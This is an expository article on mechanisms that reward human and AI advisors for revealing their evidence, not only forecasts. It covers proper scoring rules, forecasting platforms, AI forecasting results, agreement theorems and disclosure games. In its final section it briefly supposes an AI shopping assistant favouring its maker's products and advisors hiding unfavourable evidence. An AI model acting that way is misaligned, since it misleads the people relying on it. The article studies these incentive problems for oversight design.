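# Mechanisms that reward AI advisors for revealing evidence as well as conclusions

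## What accuracy scoring pays for and what it leaves unpaid

Evidence elicitation is the problem of rewarding an advisor so that the advisor reveals the facts behind a conclusion as well as the conclusion. It is part of information elicitation, a field in which economists and computer scientists study how to reward people for telling the truth about what they know. The advisor may be a person, such as a doctor or a market analyst, or an AI system that has read far more than its users. In either case, someone else has to act on the advice without having seen the facts behind it.

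The *advisor* holds *private evidence*, meaning facts, data or arguments that the *overseer* lacks. The overseer receives the advisor's reports and has to form a belief or make a decision. The advisor can give a *forecast*, which is a probability for each possible outcome, and can add a *rationale*, which describes the evidence and reasoning behind the forecast. Some outcomes become known later, as in an election, but others never do, or become known too late for anyone to base a payment on them.

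Suppose a manufacturer wants to know whether a shipment of parts will arrive by Friday. An advisor who has done no research puts the chance at 0.5. Checking the port's unloading records would move that estimate to 0.8 or 0.2, but it would take the advisor some time. This is the easy case, because the manufacturer will learn on Friday whether the parts came and can pay the advisor for accuracy.

### How a scoring rule makes honesty pay

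A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. Some natural formulas reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of paying a weather forecaster in proportion to the probability placed on whatever happened. A forecast of *q* for rain pays *q* dollars if it rains and 1 − *q* dollars if it stays dry. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.8 expects to earn 0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.6*q* dollars, which is highest when *q* is 1. The forecaster therefore earns 80 cents on average by claiming to be certain of rain, but only 68 cents by honestly reporting 0.8.

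A scoring rule is *proper* if advisors maximise their expected pay by reporting the probability they actually believe. The *log score*, one of the most common proper rules, pays the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Suppose the advisor has checked the port records and now believes there is a 0.8 probability that the parts will arrive. The table compares three possible reports. Its last column gives the result under the quadratic score, another common proper rule, which deducts the squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the parts arrive, 0 if they don't).

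| Report | Log score if the parts arrive | Log score if they don't | Expected log score | Expected quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.511 | −0.916 | −0.592 | 0.200 |
| 0.80 | −0.223 | −1.609 | **−0.500** | **0.160** |
| 0.95 | −0.051 | −2.996 | −0.640 | 0.183 |

Reporting honestly maximizes an advisor's expected score under both rules. Under the log score, an advisor with belief *p* who reports *q* expects a score of *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). The slope in *q* is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only where *q* equals *p*. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) state in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* that, for any number of outcomes, the expected log score reaches its maximum only at the true belief.

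The log score penalizes overclaiming at 0.95 more than hedging at 0.6, and the quadratic score does the reverse. The log score's penalty for confident errors is severe and has no limit. A report of 0.999 that turns out wrong scores about −6.9. An overseer who can't collect unlimited losses can use the quadratic score, known on forecasting platforms as the Brier score.

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so an overseer has to add a fee to attract volunteers. Suppose the manufacturer pays $200 plus $100 for each point of log score. Neither number changes which report is best, but both matter later.

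### Gathering, reporting and sharing

An overseer wants an advisor to gather evidence, report an honest probability, and share the evidence. The table dealt with honest reporting, but accuracy scoring also rewards gathering evidence. At $200 plus $100 a point, an advisor who skips the port records and reports 0.5 expects to earn $130.69, while one who reads them and reports 0.8 or 0.2, depending on their contents, expects $149.96. Reading the records raises the advisor's expected pay by $19.27, so the advisor will look them up if doing so costs less than that.

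This holds beyond the example. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that under any strictly proper rule (one where honesty is the only best report), extra information never lowers the expected score, and raises it if the information might change the forecast. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* shows that the value of learning something equals the expected loss from leaving it out of one's forecast. So an advisor who keeps evidence out of *the number* earns less on average. One who has read the records and believes 0.8 but reports 0.5 forfeits the same $19.27.

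An advisor paid only for accuracy loses no money by withholding evidence from the overseer. Suppose two advisors read the records and both report 0.8, but only one attaches a copy and a paragraph of explanation. Each collects $177.69 if the parts arrive and $39.06 if they don't, because the formula uses only the forecast and the outcome. If the paragraph took ten dollars' worth of the first advisor's time, that advisor finishes ten dollars behind the other. Writing a paragraph costs an AI system far less, but the system still earns nothing extra for it.

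Paying more for accuracy doesn't encourage the advisor to share its evidence. At $1,000 a point, the records are worth $192.74 to the advisor, so it will investigate much more, but it still gains nothing by attaching them. The overseer therefore still receives only a number, though from a better-informed advisor.

All this assumes that the advisor cares only about the payment. People also explain themselves out of habit, pride or conscience, and an advisor who cares what the overseer decides has separate reasons to show some evidence and hide the rest. A scoring rule does not create or correct these motives.

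### Which rules buy the most research

All proper scoring rules reward gathering evidence, but some do it better than others. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) works out which do it best in a simple case. A coin has an unknown chance *p* of landing heads, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. Someone will flip it tomorrow. Today the advisor may flip it any number of times, at a cost of *c* per flip, and then reports a probability of heads, which is scored against tomorrow's result. After *n* flips with *k* heads, the correct report is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

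The advisor goes on flipping until one more flip would add less than *c* to the expected score. Write *R*(*p*) for the expected score of an honest advisor whose belief is *p*. An extra flip after *n* flips adds roughly *p*(1 − *p*)*R*″(*p*)/2*n*², where *R*″ measures how sharply the curve of expected scores bends at that point. Setting this equal to *c* gives the stopping point:

*n* ≈ √( *p*(1 − *p*)*R*″(*p*) / 2*c* )

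For the log score, *p*(1 − *p*)*R*″(*p*) is 1 for every *p*, so the advisor makes about 1/√(2*c*) flips regardless of the coin's bias. That is about 71 flips if each costs 0.0001 points. For the quadratic score, *R*″ is constant, so the number of flips is proportional to the square root of *p*(1 − *p*). The advisor makes the most flips when the coin is nearly fair, and fewer than half as many when it lands heads 95% of the time. This difference matters to an overseer who mainly cares about rare events.

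In the formula, average error is proportional to the fourth root of the cost per flip. To halve the error, an overseer must cut the cost per flip to one-sixteenth or, equivalently, multiply the stakes by sixteen.

Neyman and colleagues summarise each rule's performance with an "incentivization index", the integral of (*x*(1 − *x*)/*R*″(*x*))^(1/4) from 0 to 1. They scale the rules so that a perfectly informed advisor earns the same average amount under each and an advisor who never flips earns nothing. If flips cost little enough, the rule with the lower index then produces the smaller average error. Exactly one rule minimises the index, and it is neither the log score nor the quadratic. If the overseer cares about squared error instead, the best reward for a report *x* above one half, when the coin lands heads, grows with *x* to the power 4/3. The theorem covers one advisor, a yes-or-no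 question and very small costs, though their simulations support it at larger costs. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) considers a family of other settings and also finds that standard choices such as the quadratic rule can be very far from optimal.

An overseer can tune a scoring rule to encourage more research, but still receives only a sharper forecast and can't tell from it how much research the advisor did. An advisor who saw three heads in three coin flips reports a 0.8 chance of heads on the next flip, and so does an advisor who saw 79 heads in 98. If the overseer then sees one flip come up tails, the right estimate drops to 0.67 in the first case and 0.79 in the second, but an overseer who has only the forecast can't tell which to use.

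### What happened on forecasting platforms

Public forecasting platforms reward accuracy on a large scale, which makes them the closest thing to a field test of accuracy scoring. On Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, two of the best known, people assign probabilities to future events and receive scores once the outcomes are known. Users can write comments explaining their forecasts, but they mostly haven't.

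Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, looked at how often the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus commented on the questions they forecast. Half commented on fewer than 10% of their questions. The lowest rate was 0.7%, and one outlier commented on 60%. On Good Judgment Open, most forecasts had a blank comment.

The effort of commenting and the lack of any reward for it would be enough to explain comment rates like these. Tournaments make the problem worse by rewarding accuracy relative to other entrants, so a forecaster who publishes good evidence not only spends time on it but also helps rivals catch up. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time, especially where money was at stake, after "realizing that it's better for me not to share." The comment rates alone can't separate this competitive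 motive from a simple lack of reward, and there is no comparison group of forecasters on flat pay, but the testimony and the theory both point to competition.

When the first round of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, with a $50,000 prize, attracted few forecasts, the organisers required each participant to post at least three comments in later rounds. A rule like that produces more comments but gives no one a reason to put their best evidence in them.

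The number of questions also discourages forecasters from documenting their evidence. Tournaments usually have thirty questions or more, because organisers need that many to tell skill from luck. A competitor gains more from spending an hour on a rough answer to a neglected question than on documenting a good answer to a finished one. Even commissioned forecasts have often been delivered without their evidence. For example, when fifty of Good Judgment's forecasters assessed the origins of Covid-19 in 2024, the published analysis listed the kinds of consideration they had used, such as base rates and the views of intelligence agencies, but not the specifics.

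Relative scoring can also reward false evidence. Sempere and Lawsen didn't consider this urgent in 2021, but they give an example from PredictIt, a political betting site. In 2017, Delphi Analytica released an apparently fake poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The price of a bet on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing the day at 70. The motive may have been mostly mischief, but anyone who had bet on the fall beforehand would have made money. Designers of schemes that reward evidence therefore need to guard against fabricated evidence.

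The platforms also had trouble getting honest reports, which proper scoring is supposed to guarantee. Good Judgment Open averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the days a question stayed open, so early forecasts made up the whole average if the question closed early but only a small part if it ran its full course. For an event with a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and no chance of happening in the rest of the year, Sempere and Lawsen calculate that the early forecast with the best expected score was 74%. Prizes for the top few places distorted reports in a different way, because a competitor aiming for third place should take risks. In their simulation of a five-question tournament with thirty rivals, a forecaster who knew the true distributions reached the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting them honestly and 17.3% of the time by misstating two of them.

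Two of Sempere and Lawsen's proposed fixes for the sharing problem tie a forecaster's pay to other people's accuracy. An organiser can score a group as a unit, so that members gain by informing each other. Or each forecaster's payment can combine their own Brier score with that of the crowd's average forecast, measured against a starting estimate. The second method works only if organisers pay the combined score directly. If they use it to divide a fixed prize pool, one forecaster's gain is again another's loss, which removes the reason to cooperate. But with direct payment nobody knows the total bill in advance, which funders dislike. Market scoring rules, which pay each forecaster for the change they make to a running forecast, start from a similar idea. Sempere and Lawsen also suggest having some people gather information and others forecast from it, and multiplying the question scores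 of forecasters whose comments are judged useful.

By 2026 much of the prize money goes to AI systems, and it still rewards accuracy. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), an account of the platform's AI programme, puts the prizes for forecasting bots at $175,000 a year. Metaculus reports that 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions in its spring 2026 tournament. The bots' makers, apart from Metaculus itself, competed for $50,000, and the ranking depended on accuracy relative to the other entrants. Metaculus hid its professional forecasters' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

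To collect their prizes, winners must fill in a survey about how their bot works, and Metaculus publishes the advice that bot makers offer each other. These disclosures describe general methods, not the evidence behind any one forecast. Metaculus shared the winning maker's description of its bot but declined to treat any part of it as an explanation for the bot's success. Metaculus also prompts its own bots to set out the time remaining, the status quo and a scenario for each answer before giving a probability. These bots therefore produce a rationale, but their score depends only on the probability.

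### How accurate AI forecasters are now

The missing evidence matters more when AI forecasts are good, because an overseer could ignore poor ones. As of late 2026, the best AI forecasts are about as accurate as those of skilled humans on ordinary questions about future events.

In the most recent direct comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026), a team of ten Metaculus professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance (*p* = 0.935). The bots had trailed by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot, down from nine in spring.

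Other evidence points the same way, though how much it proves is disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in past forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts came from a single round in 2024, so the comparison sets improving AI systems against a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair, and the Institute lists the old baseline among its own caveats. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus result, where people and bots answered the same questions in the same season. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a change of mind by someone who had written a year earlier that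 language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition. De Neufville works with one of the companies whose agents compete there.

The bot team's score in the spring tournament was statistically indistinguishable from the professionals' score, but that doesn't mean the two were equal. The plausible range for the bot team ran from 4.87 points behind the professionals to 2.37 ahead. The result is still strong enough to conclude that an overseer with ordinary forecasting skill can no longer expect to catch an AI advisor's mistakes by comparing its forecast with their own.

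Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that this record comes only from questions about what will happen. Overseers making decisions more often ask what will happen *if* they take some action. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested the AI systems of the time on such conditional questions, and they did significantly worse. Nobody has yet shown that the newer systems' accuracy extends to these questions. A track record is also harder to build for conditional questions, because only the action the overseer takes produces an outcome to score.

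## When a probability is enough and when the overseer needs the evidence

An overseer who only wants an accurate probability may not need the evidence behind it. A designer can check this by comparing the best probability the overseer could work out from the advisors' forecasts with the one the overseer would reach after seeing everything the advisors saw. The difference in expected log score measures how much accuracy the overseer loses by receiving only forecasts. With one honest, competent advisor and an overseer who has no additional evidence, the loss is zero because the overseer can adopt the advisor's probability. With several advisors, or an overseer who has additional evidence, the loss depends on how the pieces of evidence interact.

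### Two coins

Two advisors each flip a fair coin in private, and an event happens exactly when the coins differ. Whichever side an advisor sees, the other coin has a 0.5 chance of being different. Both honestly report 0.5 and score ln 0.5 = −0.693. Anyone who saw both coins would know the outcome and score 0.

No method of averaging or weighting the forecasts can close this gap, because both advisors report 0.5 however the coins land. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) call this a false consensus in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*. Higher pay doesn't help either, because each advisor earns as much as someone who never looked at their coin, and neither advisor can expect to earn more by reporting a different number.

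The same thing can happen with the manufacturer's parts. Suppose one advisor knows which of two ships is carrying them, and another knows which of the two has broken down. If the first thinks both ships are equally likely to have broken down, and the second thinks both are equally likely to be carrying the parts, each puts the chance of arrival at 0.5, though together they know whether the parts will arrive.

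### What advisors can learn from each other's forecasts

Advisors who see each other's forecasts can revise their own, and a good deal of theory covers how much they can learn this way. It begins with *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976), which considers two people who start with the same probabilities and then see different evidence. The paper proves that if their current forecasts are common knowledge, the two forecasts must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the forecasts, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

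The proof starts with all the situations that remain possible given what is common knowledge. If the first person would forecast 0.7 in every one of them, the event's probability across the whole set is 0.7. If the second person would forecast 0.6 in every one, the probability across the same set would also have to be 0.6, which is a contradiction.

Aumann's illustration uses a coin of unknown bias, like the one in the earlier example. Each person sees one toss, the first heads and the second tails, so their forecasts of heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. Each can work out the other's toss from the forecast, and both move to 1/2. If instead the first saw three heads and a tail, and the second three tails and a head, their forecasts would again be 2/3 and 1/3, but neither would know how many tosses the other saw. The first person should move to 4/7 if the forecast of 1/3 came from a single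 toss, and to 1/2 if it came from four. They have to keep exchanging revised forecasts until they agree.

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that such an exchange always ends in agreement if each person's evidence can take only finitely many forms. The agreed forecast may still differ from the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence, as the two coins show. But the paper also finds that such failures are rare in its setting, where one exchange of forecasts has probability 1 of giving the same answer as sharing the evidence.

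The reason is that an exact forecast usually identifies the evidence behind it. Suppose each private coin lands heads 51% of the time. An advisor who sees heads now reports 0.49, and one who sees tails reports 0.51. Anyone who knows the bias can work out from the two reports how both coins landed, and so know the outcome.

An overseer shouldn't count on this, because it works only if everyone knows the exact bias and nobody rounds. If the advisors round to the nearest 5%, both report 0.5 and the false consensus returns. When the scoring rule pays $100 a point, rounding costs each advisor about two cents on average, so the rule does almost nothing to prevent rounding.

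The overseer also cannot assume that advisors who keep agreeing have nothing left to tell each other. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) construct a conversation in which two perfect reasoners take turns and each say 1/4 twice, then both move to 3/4. Most of the repetitions carry information, because some kinds of evidence would have made the speaker certain, and saying 1/4 again rules those out. Any finite series of forecasts, however erratic, could come from two rational people, unless one claims certainty and the other then disagrees.

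### Substitutes and complements

Agreement is a better sign of accuracy for some kinds of evidence than for others. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) calls two pieces of evidence *substitutes* if learning one is worth less once you know the other, and *complements* if it is worth more. The value of a piece of evidence here is how much it reduces the forecast's expected error.

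With the two fair coins, a forecast of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25. Seeing one coin doesn't reduce that error, but seeing the second as well reduces it to zero, so the coins are complements. Two copies of the same port records are perfect substitutes, since the second adds nothing for anyone who has read the first. Complements also give advisors a reason to wait for others to speak first, which is a separate problem for the designer.

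Frongillo and colleagues prove that if two advisors' evidence consists of substitutes, and remains so whatever they have revealed so far, then advisors who nearly agree are also close to the forecast they would make with all the evidence. If *ε* is a quarter of the average squared gap between their forecasts, the average squared distance from the fully informed forecast is at most 10*ε*^(1/3). This guarantee is loose, since the advisors would have to agree to within about 0.00006 to ensure a typical distance of 0.1 or less. Real advisors may do much better than this worst-case bound.

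Kong and Schoenebeck define substitutes and complements more narrowly and get a more useful bound. Pieces of evidence are substitutes if they are independent *given the outcome*. Among shipments that arrive on time, for example, one advisor's evidence would give no hint of the other's, and the same would hold among shipments that arrive late. Pieces of evidence are complements if they are independent before anyone knows the outcome, as two separate coin flips are.

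They measure the value of evidence by how much it raises the expected log score, a quantity known as conditional mutual information. When pieces of evidence are substitutes in their sense, their combined value is never more than the sum of their separate values. So if none of *n* advisors could raise the expected score by more than *ε* by revealing the evidence they still hold, all the hidden evidence together is worth at most *nε*. With five advisors and 0.01 points each, the overseer is missing at most 0.05 points. If the advisors agree exactly, the overseer is missing nothing, as *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) also proves. The two coins are not substitutes, because each is worth 0 alone and the pair is worth 0.693.

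Forecasts are also easy to combine when the advisors' evidence is independent given the outcome. Suppose the parts start with an even chance of arriving, and two advisors both report 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1. The overseer multiplies the odds to get 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. Reading the evidence would not make that forecast more accurate.

Weaker conditions can be enough if the overseer aims for less. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) study two parties who hold different data about the same cases and exchange only predictions. Their main condition is that whenever a model using both sets of data beats a constant guess, some model using only one set also beats that guess, at least slightly. The parties can then do as well as the best model in a chosen class of models that use both sets. The two coins fail this condition because seeing only one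 coin doesn't improve on a constant guess of 0.5.

Collina and colleagues also prove that when two ideal reasoners with the same starting probabilities agree, their shared estimate is at least as accurate as the best linear formula using all their data. This holds for any kind of evidence, but the guarantee may be weak. For the two coins, the best linear formula always predicts 0.5.

### Evidence that partly overlaps

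Most advisors have some sources in common. If the two who reported 0.8 had both read the same port records, the right probability would be 0.8, and an overseer who multiplied the odds to get 0.94 would be counting the records twice. The mistake can be larger for rare events. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times as likely to come up positive in people who have it as in people who don't. One positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%, and a second, from a test that errs independently, raises it to about 9%. But if the second test always repeats the first one's errors, the probability stays at about 1%.

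Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, built a model of partly overlapping evidence that gives the gap a size. They later use it to justify a payment rule. The model works in log odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0 when *p* is 0.5. Three numbers describe the advisors' evidence:

- The strength *τ* is how far one advisor's evidence moves the log odds towards the truth on average. The actual shift varies around this average, following a normal distribution with variance 2*τ*.
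- The overlap *ρ* is the share of an advisor's evidence that any one other advisor also has, from 0 to 1.
- The rate *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly new evidence runs out as more advisors report. The first advisor's evidence is all new. For advisor number *t* after that, the new share is (1 − *ρ*)^(1 + (*t* − 2)*α*).

In this model, a rationale lists the pieces of an advisor's evidence separately, so readers can count each piece once. Without rationales, the overseer has only each advisor's total.

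With a starting probability of 0.5, a strength of 1, an overlap of 0.5 and five advisors, each advisor's own evidence gives log odds of 1 on average, or a probability of 0.73. An overseer who added up the five totals would count the common evidence repeatedly and reach 5 on average, or 0.99. The best correction is to multiply the sum by 1/(1 + (*t* − 1)*ρ*), which is 1/3 here. That gives expected log odds of 5/3 = 1.67, or a probability of 0.84.

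When advisors give rationales, the overseer adds up only the new evidence. At *α* = 1, the five advisors' new shares are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, so the expected log odds are 1.94, which corresponds to a probability of 0.87. As *α* approaches 0, the new share from each advisor after the first approaches 1/2, and the expected log odds approach 3, a probability of 0.95. The table gives the expected log odds for other numbers of advisors.

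| Advisors | Forecasts only | Rationales, *α* = 1 | Rationales, *α* = 0.5 | Rationales, *α* near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 2.28 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.63 | 5.50 |
| Limit as advisors are added | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.71 | none |

When *α* is 1, the overseer eventually reaches the same answer with or without rationales, but needs far fewer advisors with them. It takes 31 advisors giving only forecasts to match five who also give rationales. When *α* is near 0, no number of forecasts alone is enough, because they can never take the log odds past 2.

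In an example of the case near 0, all five advisors have read the same news report, which makes up half of each one's evidence, and each has also made a private phone call. The overseer wants to count the report once and every call in full, for a total of 0.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 3. But each forecast mixes the report with a call, so the overseer has to shrink both together. With a weight of 1/3 on each forecast, the calls count for a third of what they should, and the report, which appears in all five, still counts 5/3 times. The correction prevents overconfidence on average, but it discards most of what the advisors learned privately.

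Rationales add nothing when *ρ* is 0 or 1. At 0, no two advisors share any evidence, so the overseer can add up the forecasts and reach 5 with or without rationales. At 1, they all have the same evidence, so any one forecast is enough and the total is 1.

This assumes that the overseer knows how much the evidence overlaps, which is a strong assumption. An overseer who has two forecasts of 0.8 but doesn't know their sources can't tell whether the combined probability should be 0.8 or 0.94. Even a bare list of sources would help. But a list doesn't show how much each source changed each advisor's forecast, so when the evidence partly overlaps, the overseer needs more than the list to reach 1.94 or 3.

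### Measuring the gap for AI forecasters

A designer can also estimate the gap by giving two panels past questions with known answers, letting one panel exchange only forecasts and the other exchange evidence as well, and comparing their accuracy. Results so far suggest that the gap is small on ordinary forecasting questions, but the tests have been narrow.

The closest test is in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 250 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket to three copies of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each copy read some documents that all three shared and some that only it had. After two rounds, the researchers averaged the three forecasts and computed the Brier score, where lower is better. Panels that exchanged arguments along with the documents they cited scored 0.1647. Panels that exchanged only numbers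 scored 0.1687, a difference that could be due to chance. Panels that exchanged nothing scored 0.1698.

How the researchers distributed the documents mattered more. When all three copies read everything and saw each other's forecasts and arguments, the score worsened to 0.1815, a statistically significant difference. The copies' forecasts converged sharply after one round. Hiding the numbers and leaving only the arguments brought the score back to 0.1649, so the copies had probably been following each other's numbers instead of reassessing the documents. On a second set of 231 questions, though, hiding the numbers wasn't enough, and panels with some private documents still did significantly better.

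None of these panels forecast very well. Giving every question the same probability, the share that resolved yes, would have scored 0.1782. Stronger models might benefit more from each other's evidence.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested models that were stronger for their time on 202 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made forecasts, read each other's forecasts and reasoning, and then revised their own. When all three had the same background information, the exchange cut their average log-score penalty by 0.020, or about 4% (*p* = 0.017). Panels made up of three copies of one model did not improve. The panels always exchanged forecasts and reasoning together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also can't show whether models benefit from pooling facts, because the background information made no measurable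 difference to their forecasts.

Neither experiment deliberately included complements. News articles about an election or a company probably each shift the forecast a little, and reporting only probabilities works well in that case. A designer whose advisors might each hold half of an answer should test with questions that can be answered only by combining two documents. The models in both experiments also had no reason to hide anything, so the results are not evidence about advisors who do.

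### Other reasons to ask for evidence

The discussion so far has assumed that the overseer wants only an accurate probability and that the advisors reason correctly. Aumann doubted that people do reason correctly. He pointed out that people who respect each other's judgement may still suspect each other of systematic errors in working out probabilities. An overseer who has the port records can check the advisor's reasoning, and might notice that the records are a month old. An overseer who has only the forecast of 0.8 would have to wait until Friday for the outcome, and one late shipment wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong.

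Evidence also lets other people contest a decision. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evidence Markets* that prediction markets show what traders believe but not why, and that decision-makers need those reasons both to trust a forecast and to justify acting on it. A shipping company about to lose a contract over a forecast of 0.2 can point out a mistake in an unloading record if it is shown the record, but it can't contest the forecast from the number alone.

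Finally, evidence can be useful for more than one question. The port records used to make the forecast for Friday can also help the manufacturer predict next week's shipment and judge whether paying for faster unloading would help. The manufacturer can't answer either question from the probability of 0.8 alone.

Some evidence is hard to share. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor's impression of a patient's mood or smell, which is difficult to encode for a model. Laws or contracts can also forbid sharing records, as they often do in healthcare. In these cases an overseer may have to settle for forecasts, but can lose less information by asking for separate forecasts on several related questions.

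## Disclosure by advisors with a stake in the decision when evidence can be checked

Many advisors care what the overseer decides. A shipping company wants the contract, and an AI shopping assistant may favour its maker's products. If the overseer can check any evidence such an advisor shows, the advisor can hide evidence but can't forge it, and the overseer can often learn a lot without paying for disclosure.

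Suppose the manufacturer is considering a shipping company, and an auditor has scored the company's reliability from 0 to 100. The manufacturer hasn't seen the score and considers every value equally likely. The company has the only certificate of the score, which it can show or withhold, and it wants the manufacturer's estimate of the score to be as high as possible.

### Why silence counts as bad news

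If the manufacturer inferred nothing from silence, it would estimate a silent company's score at 50, the average. Any company scoring above 50 would then gain by showing its certificate. Only companies scoring less would stay silent, and their average is 25. Once the manufacturer works this out, it lowers its estimate to 25, so companies scoring between 25 and 50 now gain by showing their certificates too. The remaining silent companies average 12.5, and the same reasoning lowers the estimate to 6.25, then 3.125, and on towards zero. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, ends with every company that scores above zero showing its certificate.

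*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyzes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more when the buyer orders more. The salesman may be vague but can't say anything false. Milgrom proves that the buyer learns everything relevant in every *equilibrium*, meaning a set of strategies from which no participant gains by departing alone. The proof requires the buyer to respond sensibly to every possible report. Without that condition, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores the salesman and the salesman reveals nothing. Sanford Grossman's work on warranties, published the same year, contains essentially the same argument.

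The proof is short. The salesman can always disclose everything, so he will choose a different report only if it leaves the buyer with an estimate at least as high as full disclosure would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so the estimates can't be too high in some cases without being too low in others. Since they are never too low, they must equal what full disclosure would have produced.

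The manufacturer should treat vague claims the same way it treats silence. If the company says only that its score is at least 60, the manufacturer should estimate 60, because a company with a score of 70 would have disclosed it.

Unravelling requires the overseer to know what evidence the advisor has and which way the advisor wants to push the decision. The advisor must also be able to show the evidence without expense or effort. The most demanding condition is that the overseer can tell when the advisor is holding something back. Milgrom points out that the buyer in this model, who plays the overseer's role, can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

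### When the advisor may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why company managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts, even when releasing it wouldn't affect future earnings. Economists now use Dye's name for models in which the advisor may have no evidence and can't prove that it has none. An advisor with unfavorable evidence can then withhold it and appear to have none.

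Suppose there is a 25% chance that a company has no certificate because the auditor never visited. The manufacturer again starts by estimating a silent company's reliability at 50, so companies with certificates showing more than 50 disclose them. This time the silent companies include some with no certificate, whose reliability averages 50, so the estimate falls only to 35. In the next rounds it falls to 33.4 and then settles at 33.3.

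To find this stopping point directly, let *q* be the probability of having no certificate, and let *t* be the score, as a fraction of 100, below which companies hide theirs. A fraction *q* of companies have no certificate and average 1/2. A fraction (1 − *q*)*t* are hiding one, and they average *t*/2. The right estimate after silence is therefore

*S*(*t*) = [*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*t*²/2] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*t*]

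A company whose score is exactly *t* must do equally well by showing its certificate or hiding it, so *S*(*t*) = *t*. Multiplying out gives (1 − *q*)*t*² + 2*qt* − *q* = 0, and the positive solution is

*t* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*)

With *q* = 0.25, this is 0.5/1.5, or one third. The company withholds scores below 33.3.

| Chance of having no certificate | Scores the company withholds | How often it stays silent | Share of silences that hide a certificate |
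|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | never | – |
| 1% | below 9.1 | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | below 16.7 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | below 33.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | below 41.4 | 71% | 29% |

Even a small chance that a company has no certificate lets many others hide low scores. If only one company in a hundred lacks a certificate, one in ten stays silent, and nine out of ten silent companies are hiding their scores. The manufacturer's estimates are still right on average but wrong in individual cases. At *q* = 0.25, it assigns 33.3 both to a company hiding a score of 5 and to an honest company with no certificate, which deserves 50.

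The overseer can respond by finding out whether the evidence exists. If the auditor publishes a list of the companies it has visited, *q* falls to zero for every company on the list and unravelling resumes. For an AI advisor, a reliable log of the documents it opened could have the same effect.

The overseer can also change the cost of disclosure. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies advisors who bear a cost *c* to show evidence, such as lawyers' fees or the loss of a trade secret. The threshold then satisfies *S*(*t*) = *t* − *c*. If showing the certificate hurts the company as much as losing ten points of the manufacturer's estimate, it withholds scores below 44.1 instead of 33.3. Even when every company has a certificate, this cost prevents full disclosure, and the company withholds scores below 20.

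A penalty for concealment or a bonus for disclosure lowers the threshold for disclosure. A penalty or bonus of ten points lowers it from 33.3 to 24.1. For companies to disclose every score, the penalty or bonus has to be 50 points, which is the gap between the worst possible score and the estimate for a company known to have no certificate. Penalties depend on someone eventually discovering the concealment. Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

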